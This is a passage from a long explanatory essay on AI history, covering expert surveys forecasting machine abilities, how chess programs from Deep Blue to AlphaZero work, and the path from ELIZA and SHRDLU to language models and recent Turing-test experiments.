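ine abilities in general come closest to an explicit forecast that bodily skills would arrive quickly. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do, which must include physical work. In 1970 *Life* magazine's article about Shakey, *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car.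 Minsky later disputed the quotation. If he did say it, he expected machines to acquire both abilities at about the same time, but he gave no view on which would be harder.

In his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, Herbert Simon considered which kinds of work would leave people with the greatest advantage over machines. He included work that requires flexible use of the senses, hands and legs in rough surroundings. He was making an economist's point about relative costs, and he thought machines would eventually be able to do such work too. Even so, his view was close to what Hans Moravec wrote in 1988, although Simon was a leader of the camp that supposedly ignored the body.

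Two of the most prominent pioneers, Turing and Simon, said that the physical side would be the difficult or costly one. The documents support a narrower complaint, that the field gave perception and movement less attention and prestige than chess, and that some researchers badly underestimated the work vision would take.

### Six forecasts from 2016

Old quotations are a poor sample of opinion because people tend to repeat the ones that turned out to be embarrassing. A survey has the advantage that its questions are chosen before anyone knows the answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied in May and June 2016. Its questions covered when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks, some physical and some mental.

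Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks, so between 24 and 52 people answered each question. Some gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible by each of three future years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. The table gives that year for six tasks, with the number of answers and what had happened by late 2026.

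| Task as the survey worded it | Answers | Years until a 50% chance | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 30 | 5.6 (2022) | Not clearly met. Robots fold clothes, but matching an employee on both speed and quality is a higher bar |
| "Physically assemble any LEGO set", given the pieces and instructions, with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | 35 | 8.4 (2024) | No clear sign that it has been met. Robots have built small brick models |
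| "Write an essay for a high-school history class" that would get high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors" | 42 | 9.6 (2026) | Met by 2023 |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race" on city streets, "using a bipedal robot body" | 28 | 11.8 (2028) | Met in substance in April 2026, over a longer distance |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 45 | 33.8 (2050) | Met on score by 2025, outside the contest itself |
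| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" fit for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove" | 31 | 43.4 (2059) | Partly met. Machines prove new theorems, but the full wording asks for more |

The essay is the simplest to score. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. Plagiarism detectors look for copied passages, and a language model mostly writes new ones. Schools have since bought software that tries to detect AI writing. If the wording also covered that software, the answer would depend on the essay and the program used.

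No robot has met the running milestone exactly as written, because the Beijing winner ran a half marathon and didn't race the world's fastest people over 5 kilometres. But its average pace was equivalent to just under 12 minutes for 5 kilometres, faster than the men's road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. Holding that pace for four times as long is presumably harder for a robot that has to manage heat and battery power, so the milestone can reasonably be considered met.

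The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada, with twelve problems worth ten points each. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The company ran the test itself, with far more computation than anyone would use for an ordinary question, and the problems had been public for nearly a year. Even with these caveats, the result came about 25 years before the date in the survey.

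Research mathematics is harder to judge. AI systems now produce original proofs, and mathematicians can check some of them with software that verifies every step. But the wording also requires the machine to choose the theorems and to prove them routinely without help. People who agree about all the proofs could still disagree about whether the machine produced them "routinely and autonomously". Acceptance by a top journal is also a slow test, since refereeing can take more than a year.

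That leaves the two tasks that respondents expected first. Robots can fold shirts and towels and build simple structures from plastic bricks, but the survey required them to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee and assemble any LEGO set, including those with thousands of pieces. The question was only about feasibility, so a laboratory might be able to build a LEGO robot even if none has done so. That explanation is less convincing for laundry, because people all over the world would pay to avoid folding it.

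Leaving aside the race, where the robot had to beat the fastest humans alive, the forecasts put the tasks in the order most people would, from easiest to hardest: laundry, toy bricks, a school essay, the Putnam contest for the best young mathematicians, and original research. The outcomes have come in nearly the opposite order. Machines wrote the essay about three years earlier than forecast and matched the Putnam entrants about twenty-five years earlier, while laundry is at least four years late if the stricter reading of its forecast is right.

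The respondents were only slightly too cautious about running, the one task in the table that needs legs. They expected it in early 2028, and it came in 2026. They underestimated how hard work with the hands would be. The survey didn't ask about ordinary walking, but its results don't suggest that researchers in 2016 thought two-legged movement was trivial.

The standards also differ from row to row. A laundry robot had to match an average shop worker, while a Putnam program had to match the best entrants in the country. This difference must explain some of the gap between the forecasts. It also makes the result more surprising, because machines met the higher standard first.

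These six tasks were selected from 32, and a different six would look less dramatic. For example, respondents expected machines to win the World Series of Poker in only 3.6 years and to write a best-selling novel in 33, so they weren't simply putting mental tasks last. They seem to have expected machines to succeed at games soon, and at the highest level of creative and mathematical work later.

The figures are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. A task given a 50 percent chance of being achieved by a certain date should miss that date about half the time, so one late task proves little. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. With about 30 answers per task, a few unusual respondents could move a date by a year or two, but they could not plausibly account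 for the Putnam forecast.

Another weakness of the survey is that it drew its respondents from machine-learning conferences, which its designers acknowledged don't represent AI as a whole. Unlike Moravec and Minsky, many respondents had probably worked only with data and software. Roboticists might have expected laundry to take much longer to automate.

The same survey asked about occupations, and the answers follow the human scale even more closely. Grace and colleagues averaged them by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. Across Europe, North America and Asia, the average estimates for automation were 10 to 13 years for truck driving, 10 to 20 for retail sales, 31 to 46 for surgery, and 80 to 124 for the job of AI researcher. People naturally see the difficulties in their own work more clearly than those in someone else's, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

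### What changed in the later surveys

The same group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, based on answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues. About 250 people judged each task, which removes most of the concern about small samples. This time the question explicitly defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

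Respondents now expected machines to produce publishable mathematics research in 22 years, which moved the date from 2059 to about 2045. Their estimate for the Putnam contest fell from nearly 34 years to less than ten. They also expected laundry, LEGO, the essay and the race within ten years. For laundry this was a postponement, because the earlier forecast date, 2022, had already passed. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, but the average change across the 32 tasks was only one year. Respondents moved 21 tasks earlier and 11 later.

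The 2023 survey also added a physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which respondents expected to be 17 years away. They had evidently come to see some manual work as difficult, but they still expected machines to wire a house about five years before they could prove theorems for the top journals. Machines have since progressed much faster at proving theorems than at wiring houses.

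In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2047. When they asked when machines could do every occupation, the answer was 2116, though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such effects of wording as a known weakness of expert surveys. One explanation that Grace and colleagues considered is that the word "occupation," unlike "task," makes people think of physical work.

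The respondents' other answers make it doubtful that they expected bodies to hold machines back and simply forgot this when a question was abstract. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), health professions (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Building and repair work didn't make the top five. Surgeons and nurses use their hands, but people do most of the listed jobs at a desk.

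The group carried out a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it covered 1,580 researchers, and the predicted date for every task moved from 2047 to 2042. The date for every occupation moved to 2098, so the gap was still 56 years. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since the survey drew its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. The researchers also answered before a robot had outrun the human record or a model had outscored the best students on the Putnam.

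## How machines came to play chess

The basic method that beat Kasparov in 1997 was already in print when Herbert Simon made his ten-year forecast for chess in 1957. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, had described it in 1950. Programmers mainly lacked computers fast enough to use it well.

### Looking ahead

A computer can't store the right move for every chess position because there are too many positions. Instead, it chooses a move by tree search. The program lists every move it could make, then every reply to each of those, then every answer to each reply, looking several steps ahead. These continuations branch out like a tree, and a single move by one side is called a half-move.

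The program scores the position at the end of each branch. A very simple scoring formula, or evaluation function, adds up the program's pieces, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. The program works backwards from these scores. It assumes the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, so it chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. Programmers call this rule minimax.

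Suppose the program has two moves, A and B. The opponent can answer A in three ways, which lead to scores of +4, +1 and 0 for the program. The opponent would choose the last, so A is worth 0. The program then looks at B and finds that the first reply would win one of its knights, for a score of −3. Since the opponent can choose this reply, B is worth at most −3, which is already worse than A, so the program can skip the other replies to B. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never makes the program choose a worse move than the full search would.

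Ideal pruning lets a chess program look about twice as far ahead for the same work. If each position allows 35 moves, looking six half-moves ahead gives 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, end positions. With ideal pruning, the program has to score only 35³ + 35³ − 1 of them, which is 85,749. This works because one good reply is enough to reject a move, so the program needs to consider every possibility only at alternate levels of the tree.

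The table shows what this means at 126 million positions per second, which was Deep Blue's average speed in 1997.

| Half-moves ahead | Without pruning | With ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 billion end positions, 15 seconds | 86,000 end positions, under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion end positions, 850 years | 3.7 billion end positions, 29 seconds |

Pruning is ideal only if the program always examines the best move first. The program can't know which move is best before it searches, so it guesses, for instance by trying captures early, and the guesses work well. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues wrote in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that a player typically has 38 possible moves, and that pruning makes the search grow about sixfold with each half-move instead of 38-fold, which is close to the ideal.

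When a chess program searches to a fixed depth and the search ends just after it captures a knight, it counts the knight as won, even if the opponent can take a piece back on the next move. Early programs sometimes gave up one piece after another, as no beginner would, to keep such false gains or to push a loss beyond the search depth. Programmers fixed most of these errors by extending the search until the captures had finished.

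### From student project to Deep Blue

Early chess programmers disagreed about whether a computer should play as people do. One camp, which included Simon and Newell, wanted programs to reason about which few moves to consider. The other concentrated on searching faster, regardless of how people played. The second camp took over in the 1970s, because each extra half-move of search added about 200 points to a program's rating. A rating measures playing strength from game results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 percent of the time.

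After that, progress was steady. A program from Northwestern University passed a rating of 2000, expert level, in 1979, and a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories passed 2200, master level, in 1983. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought around a chip that one of them had designed. It examined 750,000 positions per second, and its builders, Hsu and colleagues, wrote that it "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing". By 1990 its rating had reached 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range.

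IBM hired three of the team, and their work there led to Deep Blue. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's designers Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes the 1997 version, an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors that controlled 480 chips made only for chess. The processors handled the first few half-moves of each search and passed the rest to the chips. Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook with a clear path up the board or a poorly protected king, and the designers set most of the values by hand. In three minutes the machine could search about twelve half-moves ahead along every line that pruning didn't rule out, and considerably further along lines where one side had few sensible replies.

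Popular accounts disagree about Deep Blue's speed. Many give 200 million positions per second, which its designers considered typical of quiet positions. It averaged 126 million during its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million. The If Anyone Builds It essay gives two billion, about sixteen times the average.

Deep Blue won the May 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov kept his title because it was an exhibition match. He lost the last game in 19 moves after playing an opening he rarely used and getting two moves in the wrong order. Six games are too few to prove which player was stronger, but within about ten years ordinary computers were stronger than every human player.

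### How people choose a move

Deep Blue could examine more than 20 billion positions in three minutes. A strong human player examines far fewer. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot began asking players to think aloud while they chose a move. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred continuations. They didn't look at more than the players just below them did, but they spent their time on better moves.

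The two methods differed much less in depth. In a 1989 interview reproduced in Winter's *Garry Kasparov*, Kasparov said he could calculate ten to 15 moves ahead when every reply was forced, but that five to seven was very good in an ordinary position. He was counting a move and its reply together, so five to seven moves is ten to 14 half-moves, about as far as Deep Blue searched, though he looked that far along only a few lines.

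De Groot found a clue to how strong players choose those lines when he showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner, showing each position for five seconds. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Their master did worse than de Groot's, probably because some of the positions came from weaker games or from the middle of an exchange. On new positions without exchanges in progress, he placed 81 percent of the pieces correctly.

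Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces at random. The master then did no better than the other two players, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master's advantage couldn't come from a generally better memory. They concluded that he saw familiar groups of four or five pieces where a beginner saw separate pieces, and that recognizing these groups also brought good moves to mind.

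Three people are a very small sample, and later experiments found that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards and search more than weak players in very complicated positions. But de Groot's main finding has held up. *Expertise in Complex Decision Making* (2011) repeated his thinking-aloud study with 22 players, from good amateurs to grandmasters, and the overall results supported him, although the strongest players searched faster than the others.

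### What Kasparov got wrong

Kasparov knew how much human players depend on judgement, and he expected a machine without it to fail. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who was having trouble. Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament.

The following year the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. According to Winter, he called the idea ridiculous and said that no machine would ever beat him, because no program would surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination. He asked whether the interviewer could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview instead. He seemed to be right that October, when he beat Deep Thought in both games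 of a short match.

Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, quotes him as saying after that match that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. Like Hofstadter, he assumed that a computer with one of these abilities would have the others, and he concluded that no computer would become champion. Someone else could have used the same assumption to predict that a champion computer would be a great playwright.

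In February 1996 Garry Kasparov played an early version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia. His *Time* article after the match, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, describes how the computer gave up a pawn in the first game. The sacrifice damaged his pawn structure and opened up the board, but he could see no forced way for the computer, playing White, to win the pawn back. He might have made the same move on instinct, but he had thought a computer never would, because he believed computers valued material above everything and couldn't understand the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. He wrote that he "could smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table, and he lost the game.

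Kasparov later found out that Deep Blue had calculated that it would regain the pawn six moves later, so by its own scoring it had sacrificed nothing. He found this reassuring. He won the match 4–2, partly by avoiding positions in which the computer had something concrete to calculate. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. He wrote that a person would have ignored the change, but the computer no longer recognised the position and couldn't find a good plan. He guessed that he had a few years left as the best player in the world, but Deep Blue beat him fifteen months later.

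Kasparov was right that Deep Blue didn't judge positions as he did, but wrong to conclude that it couldn't find the moves his judgement led him to. A player can give up a pawn because the resulting position feels strong, or because a long calculation shows that the pawn comes back, and the move is the same. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, published after his defeat in 1997, Kasparov described the sacrifice in nearly these terms, as pure calculation that coincided with human logic.

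If Anyone Builds It treats Kasparov's prediction as an example of mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must be rigid, literal and uncreative, like a stereotypical machine. That fits what he said in 1989, but the essay quotes his astonishment at the pawn sacrifice and omits his explanation of it, which is close to the essay's own. By the time he wrote the article, Kasparov understood how a machine could find a human-looking move, but he still underestimated how much machines would improve as their search got faster.

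In the 1997 match Kasparov made the opposite mistake. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a programming fault near the end of the first game made Deep Blue choose a move at random. Looking for a reason behind the move, Kasparov and his team found that the obvious alternative would lose after more than twenty moves, and they concluded that the computer had seen that far. In the second game Deep Blue ignored a pawn he offered as bait, and he resigned in a position he could have drawn. He began to suspect that a person was helping it. After the match IBM gave him the computer's records, which listed the lines it had considered but not the kind of reasons a human player would give.

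### Engines that learned by playing

Deep Blue's designers had to specify what made a position good. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. It played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours and used reinforcement learning to train a neural network on the results. Given a position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. These estimates served some of the same purposes as a chess master's pattern recognition.

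AlphaZero still searched, but much more selectively. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. The training was quick, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games.

Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, and current engines combine such networks with search. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Stockfish would play worse without its network, and much worse if it could look only one move ahead. So judgement helps a machine play chess, as Kasparov thought, though Deep Blue had managed with very little of it.

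Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts today's engines at a rating of about 3600. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, because engines earn theirs mostly against one another, but the gap is clearly enormous. When a reader suggested that the world champion might be able to compete with an engine if he had more time, Friedel cited an expert's view that with unlimited time the champion could hope for one draw in ten games.

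### Chatbots at the chessboard

None of these engines can talk about the game or anything else. Chatbots can, and they were trained on an enormous amount of text about chess, so they are a good test of whether conversation and chess, which people regard as intellectual abilities, go together in machines.

A chess engine can't make an illegal move, because it chooses from a list of legal ones. A language model writes its move as text, and nothing guarantees that the move is legal. It also has to work out the position from the moves so far, unless someone describes the board to it each turn. In June 2025 the engineer Robert Caruso had ChatGPT play a 1979 chess program on an emulated Atari console. ChatGPT mixed up rooks and bishops, repeatedly lost track of the pieces, and lost to the program's beginner level. This was one informal experiment, with a model that didn't reason at length before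 answering.

A better test followed in August 2025, when Google's data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. They had no access to chess engines, and a model that failed four times to produce a legal move lost the game. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games this way, none of which lasted more than eight moves. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, guessed while commenting on the final that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. An average tournament player is rated roughly 1200 to 1500.

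*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani et al., 2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Anyone who has played for a few weeks should beat such an opponent nearly every time, but many of the models couldn't win consistently or even finish their games without breaking the rules or the instructions. Some of the best models also played against a chess engine set to different strengths, and their highest estimated rating was below 800.

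In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings and played much better than the previous Gemini models. Those rankings compare language models only with one another, so they don't show how the leaders would do against a good human player. The models tested in 2025 have all had successors since, so their results aren't reliable evidence of what chatbots can do now.

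Language models' weakness at chess doesn't come from their type of neural network. In 2024 a DeepMind team trained the same kind of network to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million chess games. Without search, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Even training on text can produce a fair player. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that an OpenAI model designed to continue text, rather than to chat, played at about 1750, although it made an illegal move in roughly one game in six. Several later chatbots that were far better at conversation played worse chess.

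A person who can explain the ideas behind the Queen's Gambit and compare two world champions' styles can be expected to know how a bishop moves twenty moves into a game. That inference was unreliable for o3 and its contemporaries, just as Deep Blue's skill at chess had not meant it could write plays. A chatbot that can write and run programs can still play well by writing a tree-search program and using it to choose the moves.

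### Why chess suited machines

Kasparov has since come round to Moravec's view, as he explained in an interview that Friedel excerpted in August 2026.

Shannon saw in 1950 why chess would suit a computer. Chess has complete rules and a definite goal, and a game against a person gives a clear measure of how well the machine is doing. The rules decide the result regardless of style, so AlphaZero could learn from the results of its games without a person to judge its play.

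Both players can see the whole position, so the computer only has to guess the opponent's next move. Practice is also easy, because a game of chess played inside a computer is a real game of chess. Someone who played one game an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 15,000 years to play as many games as AlphaZero played in training. A robot can practise walking in a simulation too, but a simulated floor only approximates a real one.

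Finally, the computer doesn't have to touch the board. At the 1997 match, a member of the IBM team sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and moved the pieces for Deep Blue. Some robot arms do move their own pieces. At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, one of them grabbed and broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who was playing against it and had moved too soon.

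## How machines came to hold a conversation

The first programs that conversed relied on surprisingly few hand-written rules, even though nobody has managed to write out the rules of conversation.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. It was the first chatbot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, who learns to speak like a duchess in Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, so chatbots were linked from the start to the Pygmalion myth, which Beguš sees behind humanlike AI.

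In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained that the program scanned what the user typed for keywords. Each keyword came with templates for cutting a sentence into pieces and patterns for turning the pieces into a reply. For example, if a user types "Sometimes you confuse me", one template matches "you" followed later by "me" and cuts the sentence into "sometimes", "you", "confuse" and "me". The matching pattern drops the first piece, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds a stock phrase in front. ELIZA replies, "What makes you think I confuse you?" "Sometimes you blorp me" would get the reply "What makes you think I blorp you?", because the rule does not depend on the meaning of the word in the middle.

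Suppose the user then types, "My boss confuses me too." The program can store a version of this sentence, and when the user later types something without a keyword, it may answer, "Earlier you said your boss confuses you too." If it has nothing stored, it gives a stock remark such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum also ranked the keywords, placing "everybody" above "I" because he thought people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind. The largest set of keywords he had tried contained about 50.

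Weizenbaum had his program, ELIZA, play a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a therapist about a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats", you assume the therapist has a reason for asking. As Weizenbaum pointed out, the user supplies this assumption. People easily credited the program with understanding because they supplied most of the meaning in the conversation themselves.

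Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In a later retelling on a Seton Hill University page, she was outraged to learn that he could read the conversations. In the book, other people made that complaint, so the retelling seems to have merged two incidents. Neither version shows that she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

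Weizenbaum didn't think ELIZA understood anything. He judged understanding by whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what they were told, so keeping a conversation going wasn't enough. ELIZA threw away nearly everything the user typed, so it had little to draw conclusions from.

### SHRDLU's blocks

Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that could draw such conclusions about a very small world. SHRDLU, which he built between 1968 and 1970, controlled a simulated arm above a simulated table with a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids. It worked out the grammar of a typed command, searched its list of objects for those that fitted the description, and planned the moves.

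One command told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. The program had to compare heights, identify "it" as the taller block, and put down what it was holding. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't know which one the user meant. It also recorded each action and the reason for it, so a user who kept asking why eventually got the answer "because you asked me to".

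SHRDLU had no camera or real arm. Its blocks existed only in the computer's memory, with exact positions, so Winograd avoided the problems that Minsky and Papert were having with Builder in the same laboratory at about the same time. It took one student about two years to get a program to discuss blocks, and a team several years to get a machine to stack them. This fits Moravec's paradox, though Winograd had also made his task easier by designing SHRDLU's world himself.

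Neither approach extended to open conversation. More keywords would have given ELIZA more replies but no knowledge of what they were about. SHRDLU had such knowledge only because Winograd could describe its world completely, which made talking about it close to a closed task. He knew how unusual that was. In one of his examples, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate revolution. Most readers see at once that "they" means the council in the first case and the demonstrators in the second. Grammar doesn't settle this, so a program needs to know something about councils and demonstrators. In open conversation, it would need similar knowledge of any subject that might come up. From 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat led a project called Cyc to enter such everyday knowledge by hand. His staff entered millions of facts and rules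 without producing a machine that could hold an open conversation.

### Predicting the next piece of text

Claude Shannon had already published a very different method in 1948, two years before he described how a computer could play chess. He produced English-like text by choosing each word according to how often it followed the one before. The text soon became nonsense because each choice depended on only one preceding word. A language model also chooses each word based on what came before, but it uses thousands of preceding words, and a neural network instead of a table of word pairs.

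A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, and gives each a number. A typical model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. The network takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She filled the kettle and made a cup of", a well-trained network might give "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.3, and nearly every other token a probability close to zero.

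If the next token in the training text is "tea" and the network gave it probability p, the training program calculates an error, or loss, of −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. After one step, the probability of "tea" might rise from 0.01 to 0.012.

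The model writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and running again. Training on prediction can teach it much more than which words tend to appear next to each other. A network will better predict how the story of the council and the demonstrators continues if its weights reflect what councils usually fear. It can learn this in training, without anyone having to enter it by hand as Lenat's staff did with such facts.

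A model at this stage continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. If someone types one, it may add three more, as if completing an exam paper. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers changed this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second network to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, released that November.

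The first stage takes nearly all the text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ in total. At the ten trillion computations per second that Moravec estimated for a human brain, this would take about 120,000 years. More recent models have used more text and more computation. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to its 2025 technical report, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. The leading companies no longer publish such figures for their best models, so the largest totals today can only be estimated.

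### Seventy-five years after Turing's paper

The most thorough attempt to check Turing's forecast about five-minute conversations came 25 years after the date he had set. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns being the judge and the human the judge had to identify. In each of the 1,023 games, the judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person.

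Some of the language models received only some background about the game and brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers ran a further experiment with 205 online workers and a 15-minute limit. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50 percent.

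| System | Persona prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 | Yes | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did when it used the persona, but without the persona its results were not significantly better than ELIZA's. Turing's forecast required a machine to fool the judge only 30 percent of the time. That was evidently a low bar, at least with judges like the online workers, since ELIZA came within three percentage points of it with them.

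A sceptic can object that the people who wrote the persona prompt deserve part of the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a chatbot without any would fail trivially by saying it is a machine. They concede that the models couldn't work out for themselves how to seem human.

A later model, ChatGPT 5.2, apparently passed a Turing test in Finnish. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports the experiment, in which games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers described the experiment to a language model and had it write the prompt for ChatGPT. They had predicted that ChatGPT would fail, because it had presumably seen far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three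 were undecided. With so few judges, the margin of error is wide, and a true accuracy of 60 percent would also fit the result. The model also had a small advantage, because it was instructed to match the length of the human's answer.

In 23 rounds, the Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign of the human, and were right twice and wrong 15 times. Some of the American judges made similar mistakes with ELIZA, judging it human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic. They were comparing the replies with a stereotype of machines as polite and correct, which is mechanomorphism. A chatbot can seem more human by breaking that stereotype.

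*The Imitation Game According to Turing* (Temtsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-party test of GPT-4 Turbo with no time limit, in which all but one participant identified the machine. The result may differ from GPT-4.5's because of the older model, the prompt or the extra time, though extra time didn't help the judges in the 15-minute games or in Finland. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with people at conversation and five other tasks, using 1,916 human judges, and found a gap that was getting smaller.

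Jones and Bergen's results show that current models can pass for a human stranger in a short typed conversation. The experiments did not test whether a model could pass as human for weeks, or with a close friend. Jones and Bergen suggest using expert judges, paying judges for correct answers, and running games that last hours.

### Easy with enough text

By most measures, conversation wasn't easy for machines. A language model passed a three-party Turing test 28 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov and nearly six decades after ELIZA. Training it took far more computation than any laboratory of the 1960s could have afforded. Machines also needed far more language than people do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained Llama on the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many.

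Machine conversation became feasible because people had already written so much down. The text includes arguments, jokes, recipes, love letters and complaints, and hardly anyone wrote it to train a machine. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English from the 1960s, contained only about a million words, so Weizenbaum couldn't have built a modern chatbot even with a modern computer.

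The text also provided the feedback needed to train the network. People can disagree about whether a reply in a conversation is good, but next-token prediction has one recorded answer, which a program can check immediately, trillions of times. Engineers trained the network on this task, and it gained much of the ability to converse as a result.

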